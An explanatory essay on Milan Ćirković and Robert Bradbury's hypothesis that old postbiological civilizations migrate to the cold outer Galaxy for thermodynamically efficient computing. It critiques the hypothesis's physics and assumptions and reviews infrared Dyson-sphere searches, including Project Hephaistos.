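# Milan Ćirković on machine civilizations and the failure of SETI

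## Why Ćirković expects old civilizations to be postbiological

Milan Ćirković is a research professor at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade and a member of the city's Center for the Study of Bioethics. He works on astrobiology, the philosophy of science and the risk of global catastrophes. His central claim is that civilizations much older than ours, if they exist, have probably become postbiological, meaning that culture and technology drive their development instead of natural selection, and that machines are typically their main form of intelligence. He also holds that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has failed so far because it looks for beings who behave as we do. He and Robert Bradbury of the Aeiveos Corporation in Seattle set out this view in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006).

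### Fermi's paradox and the radio search

Over lunch in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "Where is everybody?", meaning visitors from other stars. The puzzle is now named after him, although the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had discussed it in print earlier. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, reduces it to two premises, that there are no extraterrestrials in the Solar System and that they have had more than enough time to get here. Estimates of how long a civilization would need to spread through the Galaxy, in person or with self-copying probes, run from one million to 100 million years, while Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. The puzzle doesn't depend on visits, since a society with a long head start might have built things large enough for our telescopes to detect, and astronomers have found none.

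The ages of other planets make the problem worse. Ćirković and Bradbury rely on calculations by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver and colleagues, who found that Earth-like planets began forming more than 9 billion years ago and have a median age of 6.4 ± 0.7 billion years. The 2006 paper puts the difference from Earth's age at 1.8 billion years, and Ćirković's 2009 review puts it at 1.9 ± 0.7 billion. Even the smaller figure is 18 times the longest estimate for settling the Galaxy. Planetary ages don't directly measure when intelligence arose, but if it takes roughly as long to appear elsewhere as it took here, many civilizations should be more than a billion years ahead of us. Work by Kipping and colleagues, which the review *SETI in 2020* (2021) summarizes, supports a similar conclusion without using planetary ages. Even if most technological species die young, the first one we meet will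 probably have had technology for far longer than humans have, because long-lived societies can be found over a longer period.

Some researchers doubt that the Fermi paradox needs explaining. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) cites Gray's argument that it is neither a paradox nor Fermi's, and the argument by Tarter, Wright and their colleagues that searches have so far covered only a small part of the possibilities. Those who accept the problem usually conclude either that Earth is a very rare kind of planet or that civilizations destroy themselves before they can spread. Ćirković and Bradbury are dissatisfied with both explanations. The first abandons the Copernican assumption that our planet is typical. The second requires self-destruction to happen separately on every inhabited world, whereas a good solution should rest on few independent causes, a requirement known in this literature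 as non-exclusivity. They propose that old civilizations exist but have no reason to expand across the Galaxy or to contact us.

Conventional SETI assumes that other civilizations are deliberately sending signals. Since Project Ozma in 1960, it has mostly used radio telescopes to listen for these signals, above all from stars near the Sun. This approach depends on assumptions about how societies change as they age. Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, writes that the founders of the field saw the search as a way to test the assumptions about biological and cultural evolution that seemed natural to them. If those assumptions are wrong, radio astronomers could detect nothing even if the Galaxy contains many civilizations.

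### Dick's postbiological universe

Ćirković replaces the founders' picture with one that comes largely from the historian of science Steven Dick. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) defines a postbiological universe as one in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. He argues for it from three premises: extraterrestrial intelligence can be billions of years old, technological civilizations can last a long time, and cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution in the long run.

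For the first, Dick starts with the oldest stars in the Galaxy, which formed 10 to 11 billion years ago, and allows about five billion years for intelligence to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth. The first intelligent beings in the Galaxy could then have appeared four to five billion years ago. Other estimates he collects lie between 1.7 and 8 billion years.

Dick acknowledges that the second premise is weaker. The lifetime of a technological civilization is the last term, L, in the Drake equation, the standard formula for estimating how many such civilizations the Galaxy contains. The only example we know is our own civilization, which gives a lower limit of about 100 years. An impact severe enough to bring down civilization might occur about every 300,000 years. Dick thinks a society with a self-sufficient branch in space could survive such impacts, in which case L might approach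 the billions of years in the first premise.

Dick's argument for machines rests on the third premise. He notes that human brain capacity has not changed in 100,000 years, while culture has changed enormously and at an accelerating pace. To predict the direction of this change, he proposes the Intelligence Principle, which holds that cultures evolve mainly through efforts to preserve and increase what people know and how well they can think. In his words, "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He argues that individuals, groups and societies seek knowledge because it gives them an advantage, and that greater intelligence allowed *Homo sapiens* to outcompete the other hominids. A society that could become more intelligent and chose not to would therefore put itself at risk. Genetic engineering could raise intelligence, but the structure of the brain limits how far,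 so Dick expects artificial intelligence to dominate.

Dick then dates the change from the arrival of electronic computers. A civilization that lasts less than 100 years after that stays biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years it may consist of hybrids of human and machine, and after 1,000 years it has almost certainly become postbiological. By this estimate, only one civilization in a million is still biological. The figure is less informative than it sounds, because Dick gets it by dividing a biological phase of 1,000 years by an assumed lifetime of one billion. If civilizations typically last 10,000 years, the same division leaves one in ten biological. If they typically last 500, most end before becoming postbiological.

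Dick acknowledges the other gaps in his argument. He assumes that machines functionally equivalent to human intelligence are possible, which philosophers such as John Searle had disputed, and argues that this assumption becomes safer the longer a civilization has to work on the problem. He allows that moral resistance like that Francis Fukuyama urged against biotechnology might slow the change, but expects such resistance to weaken over long periods. He also grants that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution, even for Earth, so he can do little more than extrapolate present trends.

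### A seventh megatrajectory

Ćirković and Bradbury adopt the Intelligence Principle and set it in a much longer history. The palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach had divided the history of life on Earth into six "megatrajectories", large steps that each added new ways for life to use its surroundings:

1. from the origin of life to the last common ancestor of everything now living
2. the diversification of prokaryotes, cells without a nucleus
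3. the diversification of single-celled eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus
4. multicellular life
5. the invasion of the land
6. intelligence and technology

The order is logical because each level of complexity has to exist before the next can evolve. Ćirković and Bradbury suggest that postbiological evolution may be the seventh. The triggers would be artificial intelligence at least equal to biological intelligence and a few comparably important technologies, such as building things molecule by molecule or extracting matter from stars.

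The way evolution works would also change with the seventh step. In Darwinian evolution, variations arise without foresight and selection keeps the useful ones. Ćirković and Bradbury instead expect an "aggregative, intentional, quasi-Lamarckian" mode. The last term refers to the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. For example, Dick says an intelligent machine could pass on everything it has learned to its successor, which no human parent can do.

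This matters for Fermi's paradox, which rests on the assumption that civilizations should fill the Galaxy because living things spread into whatever space is open to them. Ćirković and Bradbury argue that territoriality and the drive to expand are products of natural selection and lose their relevance once selection no longer shapes a civilization. A billion-year-old society might then have no wish to settle the Galaxy.

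The megatrajectories base Dick's extrapolation on nearly four billion years of life's history instead of a few decades of computing, but they do not make the seventh step any more certain. Multicellular life needed single cells first, but that does not mean single cells had to lead to multicellular life. Similarly, the sixth level may be necessary for a seventh without producing one. Knoll and Bambach also identified the megatrajectories in hindsight, from the history of a single planet.

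Ćirković and Bradbury claim less than the word "postbiological" suggests. They treat complete or partial abandonment of biological bodies as one option among several. They decline to say whether advanced societies are best described as "being computers" or as "having computers", and they expect postbiological life to be at least as diverse as biological life has been. Their argument requires only that the mainstream of such societies strongly wish to compute efficiently, since in their proposal this is why societies move their computing to the cold outer Galaxy. Ćirković (2018), in *Post-postbiological evolution?*, describes as commonplace the assumption that technology will soon replace our biology entirely, which is a stronger claim than the 2006 argument requires. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, gives a biological reason for distinguishing the two claims: new forms of life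 do not necessarily extinguish old ones, and prokaryotes flourished after eukaryotes appeared.

*Expanding World Views* (2021) raises the possibility that biological intelligence always remains coupled with machine intelligence. If so, most minds would never leave biology behind, and Dick's postbiological universe would not come about. This would not refute the weaker claim, because a coupled society could still care a great deal about its computers.

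Ćirković and Bradbury write about "advanced technological civilizations", or ATCs. They think a precise definition is unnecessary and even undesirable, but they suppose that ATCs are stable for well over a million years. In a footnote, they propose as a test that an ATC be immune, as a community, to every kind of natural catastrophe. In his 2009 review, Ćirković adds that an ATC can manipulate matter and energy on a large scale, and that the effects of its industry and computing should in principle be detectable across interstellar distances. Because longevity is part of the definition, Ćirković and Bradbury don't have to argue, as Dick did, that civilizations last. The open question is how many societies ever become ATCs.

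### The assumption about motives

This argument generalizes from one case, humanity, which has not completed the transition that the argument treats as normal. The Copernican assumption helps if our future is as typical as our position in space, but Ćirković treats that as a research question in *Enhancing a Person, Enhancing a Civilization* (2017). Olev Vinn doubts an earlier step, that advanced intellect leads to technological civilization. He argues in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* that people who assume this may be mistaking human history for a cosmic norm.

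Ćirković has himself used an argument of this kind against a rival idea from the novelist Karl Schroeder, who imagined that intelligence is a passing adaptation, which species lose once their environment no longer favors it. In his 2009 review, Ćirković calls this a form of inductivist fallacy because it assumes that future evolution must work as past evolution did. This objection is fair, but it is awkward for Ćirković because he is an ally of Dick, whose method is to extend present trends into the future.

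Another difficulty with the Intelligence Principle is that it is a claim about what societies want. Dick argues that societies that neglect intelligence lose to those that do not, but an ATC faces little of that pressure. Natural catastrophes no longer threaten it, its nearest equals may be many light years away, and by Ćirković and Bradbury's own account it no longer evolves by natural selection. A society that directs its own evolution could decide that it is intelligent enough.

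Ćirković and Bradbury call the last of their eight assumptions the "most controversial". It holds that ATCs will tend to maximize the efficiency of their information processing, however different their biology and culture. They defend it by considering where very old societies might end up. An ATC will eventually reach the limits set by physics and cosmology, and will foresee them long in advance. It can then drift toward one of two extremes. One is a life of pleasure in the widest sense, which they compare to the Roman Empire, and the other is the pursuit of the greatest achievements open to it, which they compare to the Greek Olympics. In either case, they argue, it will want as much computing capacity and efficiency as it can get.

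The defence has some merit, since civilizations with very different values could all need computing power, which is useful for many ends. A society that plans for billions of years on a finite stock of energy also has good reason not to waste any. But the two extremes leave out a society that wants a moderate amount of either and then stops, or one whose religion or politics forbids the enterprise. The argument about pleasure also works much better for ATCs that are computers than for those that merely have them. If minds run on machines, more efficient computing means more experience for the same energy. Biological hedonists with good computers would have no such reason to keep improving them, so here the argument depends on the stronger reading of "postbiological" that Ćirković and Bradbury said they did not need.

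The assumption can guide a search if it holds for a fair number of civilizations, but to solve Fermi's paradox it must hold for nearly all of them, because a single old society that preferred expansion could have filled the Galaxy many times over. In the 2009 review, Ćirković complains that William Newman and Carl Sagan, after much mathematics, had to conclude that the answer depended on the politics and ethics of advanced societies. He finds that sort of answer deeply unsatisfactory. Yet he concedes in the same review that his and Bradbury's solution "modestly violates" non-exclusivity, to a degree that depends on how universal the wish to optimize resources is.

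## The 2006 proposal: computing civilizations move to the cold outer Galaxy

Old civilizations that care about efficient computing would have a physical reason to prefer cold places. Ćirković and Bradbury base their "migration hypothesis" on this, proposing that ATCs tend to move their computing facilities toward the colder regions of the Milky Way, mostly its outskirts. They think whole civilizations will move if postbiological evolution predominates, as Dick expects. Astronomers who listen to stars near the Sun would then be searching the wrong part of the Galaxy.

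### Why temperature matters to a computer

A bit of memory that might hold either 0 or 1 carries a small amount of entropy, or disorder. Erasing the bit, by setting it to 0 whatever it held before, removes this entropy from the memory. The second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much entropy to appear somewhere else, and computers normally get rid of it as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of whatever receives the heat and k is Boltzmann's constant. An amount of energy E therefore pays for at most

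I = E / (kT ln 2)

erased bits. This is the Landauer limit, which Ćirković and Bradbury call the Brillouin inequality. At a room temperature of 300 K, one joule pays for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. At 2.7 K it pays for about 110 times as many. That is the temperature of the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the radiation left over from the early universe, which fills all of space.

The limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer can in principle avoid most erasures by storing every intermediate result, outputting the answer and then retracing its steps to the starting state. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that even this "reversible" computer must erase bits to correct its errors. A civilization with a finite stock of energy can therefore do only a finite amount of computing, though it can do more if it gives off its heat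 somewhere colder.

### How much colder is the outer Galaxy?

The artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested in 1971 that advanced computers would give off their heat into the cosmic microwave background (CMB). Ćirković and Bradbury reply that no computer inside the Galaxy can get quite as cold as the CMB, because starlight warms it. Interstellar gas adds very little heat by comparison. Near the Sun, ultraviolet light delivers about a million times more heat to a dust grain than collisions with gas atoms do.

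Beyond about 65,000 light years from the Galactic centre, nearly all the stars lie closer in, so the intensity of their combined light falls roughly as 1/R², where R is the distance from the centre. A solid body warms until it reaches a temperature T at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs. Because the energy it radiates is proportional to T⁴, T is proportional to 1/√R. The number of bits per unit of energy is proportional to 1/T, so it grows as √R, and doubling the distance increases it by about 41%.

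This rule leaves out the CMB, which Ćirković and Bradbury treat as a floor that the temperature approaches at great distances. They did not work out how soon this floor becomes important, but it can be checked from their figures. They put the energy density of starlight near the Sun at 7 × 10⁻¹³ erg per cubic centimetre and that of the CMB at 4 × 10⁻¹³. A large black body absorbs all the radiation falling on it. If it has no power source of its own, it settles at the temperature T where aT⁴ equals the total energy density, with a = 7.57 × 10⁻¹⁵ erg cm⁻³ K⁻⁴. That temperature is 3.5 K near the Sun and 2.7 K with the CMB alone. Moving from the Sun's neighbourhood to the coldest possible place therefore gains only about 29%.

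Such a body never achieves the 41% gain. At 65,000 light years, where the rule begins to apply, starlight has only a third of the CMB's energy density, given the Galactic luminosity that Ćirković and Bradbury use. The body is already at 2.9 K, so doubling the distance gains about 5%.

Ćirković and Bradbury write that the efficiency limit "rises considerably" beyond about 33,000 light years. They started from models of interstellar dust, which is warmer than a large body in the same light. Dust grains are smaller than the wavelengths at which cold objects radiate, so they lose heat poorly. Ćirković and Bradbury corrected for this before plotting the efficiency of large computers. But with their energy densities, the limit for a black body can't rise more than 29% between the Sun and intergalactic space, and it would rise less for a computer with a coating that reflects starlight.

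Nearly all of the gain in efficiency comes from moving away from a star. A computer that moves from 300 K to interstellar space near the Sun becomes about 86 times as efficient, and a civilization could make that move without crossing the Galaxy.

### Matter, metals and the technological zone

The share of elements heavier than helium, which astronomers call metals, also falls with distance from the Galactic center, by about 15% for every 3,300 light years. Ćirković and Bradbury argue that this favors the outer Galaxy, even though machines need metals. Stars made the metals by fusion, which turns only about 1% of the mass involved into energy, and most of that energy left the Galaxy long before the first ATCs arose. Ćirković and Bradbury think an ATC would prefer unburnt hydrogen, which it could fuse under control to make the heavy elements it needs while keeping the energy.

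This argument adds little to the case for moving. Metals make up less than 2% of the Sun's mass, so matter in the inner Galaxy also has plenty of hydrogen. In later work, Sandberg, Ćirković and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away less than 0.07% of its mass over its life. They conclude that stellar fusion is not a major waste for a civilization that can convert mass into energy.

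The outer Galaxy is safer, however. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts heat computers and endanger life, and Ćirković and Bradbury expect these effects to become very small beyond about 50,000 light years from the centre. They doubt that preventing these explosions throughout the Galaxy would ever be worthwhile for an ATC that could move away from them.

Matter thins out toward the edge of the Galaxy, which limits how far out an ATC can settle. In Ćirković and Bradbury's model, the density of ordinary matter falls exponentially, by a factor of e about every 10,000 light years. Dark matter thins more slowly, as 1/R², so an ATC that could use it might settle farther out. They call the region between the inner and outer limits the Galactic technological zone, a ring around the edge of the Milky Way where ATCs are most likely to be. They model it on the Galactic habitable zone, the region where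 conditions favor life, and accept that some ATCs will live elsewhere.

Under the exponential model, the ring is a poor location for a civilization that needs ordinary matter. Between the Sun and 65,000 light years, the density of that matter falls by a factor of about 55, while efficiency rises by less than 29%.

Ćirković and Bradbury say that efficiency gains would soon make up for whatever resources the move used, and a rough estimate supports them. At a thousandth of the speed of light, the trip from the Sun's orbit to 65,000 light years from the galactic center takes about 39 million years, which is short for a civilization a billion years old. Even with an engine that wasted 99% of its energy, speeding up and slowing down would take only about 1% of the energy available from fusing a mass of hydrogen equal to the mass being moved.

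### City-states and empires

Ćirković and Bradbury expect ATCs to be compact, more like city-states than colonial empires. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) develops this comparison into two deliberately simple models. An empire-state treats limits to growth as soft and spreads from star to star, while a city-state treats them as hard, imposes some on itself and concentrates on using what it has better. The city-state stays in its home planetary system, perhaps with a few neighbouring ones, partly because signal delays between distant parts would slow its computing.

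His main argument is still that the drive to expand should fade along with natural selection. He now uses it against transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology. Many of them explain human expansion by natural selection but expect our postbiological descendants to keep expanding. He adds that interstellar colonization would be expensive, especially where others already live, and that it would destroy native biospheres. The military forces it required could also be turned on a civilization's own citizens. He also argues from human history that city-states have been far more common than empires, of which he counts no more than two dozen, but he admits that this is his weakest argument.

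The city-state model also explains why such civilizations would be hard to see. Ćirković compares them to a city with efficient street lamps, which let little light escape into the sky. An efficient civilization wastes less energy, so it is harder to detect from afar. Ćirković and Bradbury also suppose that these civilizations would have little reason to contact us, because they would gain little from talking to minds with a trillionth of their capacity. They might also prefer to leave young civilizations alone in case one stumbled on a better design for a computer.

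The argument about motives leaves out the most practical reason to expand, which is that a civilization with no urge to reproduce may still want more fuel for its computers. Sandberg and colleagues, with Ćirković as a co-author, assume that "nearly all goals benefit from more resources". On that assumption, even an efficient civilization gains from expanding. If it doubles both its efficiency and its fuel, it can do four times as much computing.

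### The eight assumptions

Ćirković and Bradbury list what their solution to Fermi's paradox requires:

1. Earth and the Solar System are not special.
2. The laws of physics hold everywhere.
3. Life, intelligence and ATCs have natural origins.
4. Matter thins and the radiation field cools with distance from the Galactic centre.
5. Habitable planets occur only in the Galactic habitable zone, but ATCs can live outside it.
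6. ATCs influence only their surroundings, without shortcuts such as wormholes, and interstellar travel stays slow and expensive.
7. Engineering on scales much larger than a planetary system stays difficult and expensive.
8. ATCs tend to maximize the efficiency of their information processing.

Most of these assumptions are common in astronomy, and the proposal depends mainly on three. The first is that the radiation field cools toward the outer Galaxy, which makes that region attractive. The second is that civilizations want to be efficient, which gives them a reason to go there. The third is that large-scale engineering is difficult, which explains why they have not rebuilt the rest of the Galaxy instead. Ćirković and Bradbury support the third by noting that astronomers have seen no galaxy-sized constructions elsewhere. But this absence is evidence of difficulty only if there are civilizations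 that would otherwise have built them, and the existence of such civilizations is in dispute.

### The computer's own heat

The 3.5 K estimate assumes a body that produces no heat, but a working computer produces heat. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, shows how much this matters when the power comes from a star. A Dyson sphere is a swarm or shell of machinery that captures most of a star's light. In the long run it must radiate away all the energy it collects, or it would keep getting hotter. Its temperature therefore depends on the star's luminosity and the sphere's radiating area. Wright can ignore radiation from the surrounding sky except for extremely large spheres.

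Wright doesn't discuss migration, but it is easy to infer that moving a 300 K Dyson sphere from the Sun's neighbourhood to the edge of the Galaxy would lower its temperature by about three parts in a billion. To get down to 3.5 K, a sphere around a star like the Sun would need a radius about 12,700 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance needs roughly the mass of the Earth. At the same thickness, the larger shell would need the mass of nearly 500 Suns.

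Wright also finds that the computing rate grows only as the fourth root of the sphere's mass, so doubling the mass raises the rate by about 20%. An efficient builder would therefore choose a small, warm sphere close to the star over a vast, cold one.

Bradbury himself had proposed "Matrioshka brains", nested Dyson spheres in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright shows that inner shells add no computing capacity at the Landauer limit. The total amount of computation depends only on how much entropy the light gains between the star's surface and the outermost shell, so that shell could do all the computing. Nesting might still help computers that work far above the limit, where a calculation uses the same energy at any temperature.

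### Erasing bits without a cold sky

A more basic objection comes from a debate about waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg and colleagues propose the "aestivation hypothesis", which applies the 2006 argument to time instead of space. The cosmic microwave background gets colder as the universe expands, so a civilization that stored its energy for long enough could eventually do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with it. The Galaxy would be silent because its old advanced technological civilizations have already claimed their resources and gone dormant.

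Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilization need not send its entropy into the CMB. The formula kT ln 2 gives the energy needed to erase a bit when the surroundings stay at a fixed temperature. But the universe is full of matter that has not reached equilibrium and can absorb more entropy. A civilization with a hot store and a cold store could run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine to erase bits and push the entropy into the cold store until the two stores reach the same temperature. This uses up negentropy, the gap between the entropy the stores have and the most they could hold. Erasing one bit of memory takes one bit of negentropy, regardless of the CMB's temperature.

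Bennett and colleagues conclude that until a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up, it has no reason to wait. It has to send its entropy into the CMB only after that point. They find that the falling temperature of the CMB gives it another reason to seize as much matter as possible, even matter already in equilibrium.

Bennett and colleagues write about waiting, so applying their result to migration is again an inference. If it carries over, an ATC could use up its local negentropy before the sky's temperature made any difference, and it would do better to go where matter is plentiful than where the sky is cold. Bennett and colleagues also note that cooling need not waste anything, because a reversible refrigerator can recover what it uses when the cold part warms up again. A civilization could then keep its computers cold in a warm region.

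Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarized his argument fairly. He and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply, but their 2017 paper already contains part of an answer to Wright. They consider a civilization with a fixed stock of energy that chooses how fast to use it. Running at lower power produces less waste heat, so the computer is colder. As long as the computer's own heat sets its temperature, the total number of bits it can erase is proportional to the power raised to −1/4. Cutting the power to a sixteenth therefore doubles the total, although the computation takes sixteen times as long.

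An ATC could take this route by leaving the stars and burning its fuel slowly. A black-body computer the size of the Earth could use about 1.5 gigawatts, the output of a large power station, before its waste heat equaled the heat it absorbed from the CMB. At the Landauer limit, it would still erase about 5 × 10³¹ bits per second. The temperature of the sky would then matter again, if the computer radiated its heat into space.

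This supports the preference for cold, dark places better than it supports a move to the outer Galaxy. Interstellar space near the Sun is already within 29% of the limit. Sandberg and colleagues also mention that the horizons of supermassive black holes can be far colder than today's CMB. The Milky Way's supermassive black hole is at its centre, so a civilization that wanted the coldest heat sink and could use it would travel inward.

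### Does it explain every civilization?

Even if the physics favored the rim, the hypothesis would still have to pass the non-exclusivity test. Ćirković and Bradbury argue that it does better than its rivals. If a hundred civilizations arose separately in the Milky Way, the claim that each destroyed itself in a war would require a hundred unrelated causes. They say the migration hypothesis needs only a few shared causes, the eight assumptions, and therefore satisfies Occam's razor, the principle that explanations should not multiply causes beyond necessity.

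The comparison with self-destruction is not quite fair, because migration would also require a hundred separate decisions. Ćirković and Bradbury count these as one cause because the same physics gives every civilization the same incentive. But the physics that makes nuclear weapons possible is also the same everywhere, so a defender of the self-destruction hypothesis could count all the self-destructions as one cause too. The two explanations differ in how reliably the shared condition produces the result, and a gain of 29% is a weak incentive for every society in the Galaxy to migrate.

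The astrophysicist Michael Hart had raised this problem in 1975 against all explanations that rely on how aliens typically behave. Wright, Mullan and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the assumption that one pattern of behavior applies to every species in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014). They find this assumption in many arguments that civilizations limit their growth in order to last, much as a city-state does.

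Ćirković later accepted much of this in a paper with Sandberg and colleagues. They write that "it only takes one unusual civilization" for such an explanation to fail. Stay-at-home civilizations may be common, they add, but are not a solid answer to Fermi's paradox because they do not rule out impatient neighbours. They propose that an old civilization could enforce restraint on others. In 2008 Ćirković had mentioned a similar idea from the writer B. Parkinson, in which efficient city-states contain any would-be empire. With containment, only the strongest civilizations would have to agree. But they would need forces or machines throughout the Galaxy, which fits poorly with compact societies that have withdrawn to its edge.

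Ćirković and Bradbury also suggest combining migration with natural catastrophes, which gives them a more modest defence. If gamma-ray bursts sterilized much of the Galaxy until fairly recently, few civilizations would have had time to become ATCs, and only those few would have to move out of sight. A smaller number makes it more plausible that they all made the same choice, but it also means that gamma-ray bursts, rather than migration, account for more of SETI's failure to find anyone.

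## What the argument tells SETI to look for, and what searches have found

If old civilizations have moved to the cold edge of the Galaxy, radio astronomers who listen to nearby stars are unlikely to hear from them. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore call conventional radio SETI "fundamentally flawed" and predict that it will go on finding nothing. They recommend looking for structures that old civilizations build and the heat those structures give off.

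### Why listening might fail

A civilization 50,000 light years from the Galactic centre would be at least 24,000 light years from us. Its astronomers would see Earth as it was during the last ice age, long before anyone here could receive a signal. They might detect life on Earth, but Ćirković and Bradbury doubt that the civilization would spend resources on messages to a planet that might never produce a technological species. They point out that dolphins and whales are intelligent but cannot detect radio signals.

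Messages that old civilizations send to one another might also be hard to recognize, because an efficient code removes repetition and pattern. Michael Lachmann, Mark Newman and Cristopher Moore showed in 2004 that a radio message in the most efficient code looks like the glow of a warm body to anyone who doesn't know the code. Ćirković and Bradbury add that such civilizations may not use radio, because sending a physical object with information written on it can take less energy.

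Most of this depends on whether anyone builds beacons. A beacon meant for strangers would be deliberately simple, so efficient coding would not hide it. The light delay doesn't rule beacons out either, because a patient civilization could aim one at every planet with oxygen in its air, and Earth has had oxygen for about two billion years. The case against listening therefore rests on the claim that old civilizations gain nothing from contact, which is another assumption about motives. In his 2006 book chapter *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context*, Ćirković more mildly calls conventional SETI "fundamentally limited and unlikely to succeed".

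### Artefacts instead of messages

The chapter proposes the name "Dysonian" for the alternative, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in 1960 that astronomers could find advanced civilizations by the infrared heat of the structures around their stars. Such a search does not require anyone to want to talk to us, and it has a much longer period in which to succeed. Ćirković cites an estimate by two defenders of radio SETI, Nebojsa Duric and Luke Field, that the Galaxy might contain a million technological societies. Even then, they concede, any two are very unlikely to be within a million years of the same stage of development. A Dyson sphere could outlast its builders, as the pyramids have outlasted theirs, so we could find it even after they were gone.

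Between them, the 2006 paper and the chapter suggest several things to look for:

- infrared waste heat from Dyson spheres and other large structures
- artificial objects that pass in front of stars and dim them in ways a planet would not
- gamma rays from antimatter burned as fuel
- large engineering works at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies, or just outside them
- artefacts in the Kuiper belt and the Oort cloud, the cold outskirts of our own Solar System, where a visiting probe could compute most efficiently

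Ćirković also argues that infrared astronomers had been searching at the wrong temperature. They expected a Dyson sphere the size of Earth's orbit, at about 300 K. A civilization that cared about efficient computing would prefer a larger, colder sphere, and he gives 50 K as an example.

In 2011 Bradbury, Ćirković and George Dvorsky developed these ideas into a research programme in *Dysonian Approach to SETI*. They presented it as a complement to radio searches and a possible middle ground between SETI's early optimists and the sceptics who conclude that we are alone. Someone who rejects the hypothesis of migration to the outer Galaxy can still accept the programme, and think that waste heat is a better target than messages.

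### What the heat searches have found

The physicist Richard Carrigan published an early all-sky search in 2009. He used data from IRAS, an infrared satellite that had catalogued about 250,000 sources in 1983, and looked for spectra that matched a full or partial Dyson sphere at 100 to 600 K. The data could reveal a sphere as luminous as the Sun out to about 1,000 light years, a volume that contains roughly a million Sun-like stars. After he removed natural objects that resemble Dyson spheres, very few candidates remained, all of them ambiguous.

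Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, has searched a larger sample. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues combined optical and infrared measurements of about five million stars within 1,000 light years. Seven M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, seemed to give off more infrared light than expected. The excess made up 7% to 17% of each star's total output and matched emission from material at 100 to 300 K. The group later added three more candidates, and the ten are now labelled A to J.

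Many of these stars probably lie in front of distant dusty galaxies. WISE, the space telescope that supplied the infrared data, blurs together objects less than 6 to 12 arcseconds apart. Radio observations showed that candidate G's excess infrared light comes from a galaxy with an active black hole, more than five arcseconds from the star. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked whether the infrared light of the other nine candidates is centred on the star, and searched deeper images for hidden neighbours. They found significant contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence of it for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Only candidates D and I showed no obvious sign of it.

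The James Webb Space Telescope has now settled the cases of D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report a background galaxy within about one arcsecond of each. In the images of D, the star supplies about 80% of the light at a wavelength of 5.6 micrometres but only about 2% at 15 micrometres, where most of the light comes from the galaxy. A Dyson sphere at the temperature Suazo and colleagues inferred would be less than 0.01 arcseconds across, far too small for the telescope to separate from its star, so the separate object beside the star cannot be one. D had shown no obvious contamination in the archival check, so candidate I could still have a galaxy hidden behind it. None of the ten candidates is a confirmed Dyson sphere.

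Other astronomers have looked for civilizations that use the light of a whole galaxy. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 extended objects in the WISE catalogue for unusual infrared colours. Dusty galaxies that are forming many stars have similar colours, so the method could rule out only civilizations that use more than about 50% to 80% of their galaxy's starlight.

In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) set limits on waste heat from 19,617 galaxies by treating all of their mid-infrared light as possible waste heat. They conclude that at most one nearby galaxy in about 6,200 could be turning 21% of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at 300 K. But they first removed galaxies whose colours suggested an active black hole or a burst of star formation, which could also have excluded a galaxy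 with a real civilization.

Olivia Curtis, Wright and colleagues avoided this problem in August 2026 by modelling the stars, dust and black hole of each galaxy from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared, though their sample had only 129 galaxies. They measured their sensitivity by adding artificial waste heat to the data and trying to recover it. In half of the elliptical galaxies they could detect a civilization that used 4% to 5% of the starlight, but in spirals it had to use about 20%. They found no waste heat in the real data, and they calculate that fewer than 2.6% of such galaxies host a civilization that turns a quarter of the starlight into heat at 300 K.

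These results count against the existence of galactic empires, which Ćirković and Bradbury did not expect to find. Their evidence that nobody builds on that scale came from an earlier search of this kind, by James Annis in 1999.

### Cold machines in the wrong place for these searches

The searches have barely tested for the civilizations that Ćirković and Bradbury expected, partly because those civilizations would be cold. WISE observed wavelengths only up to 22 micrometres, where a Dyson sphere at 50 K is about 50 times fainter than one at 300 K with the same total power. At 12 micrometres it is several hundred thousand times fainter. Curtis, Wright and colleagues apply their limits only to structures warmer than 100 K, because below about 25 K a swarm of machines would emit nothing in the bands they used.

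In 2016 Brian Lacki covered the coldest case by searching the Planck satellite's catalogue for entire galaxies hidden behind screens slightly warmer than the CMB. He found none among roughly three million galaxies, but his search could not have detected a civilization that occupied only a small part of its galaxy.

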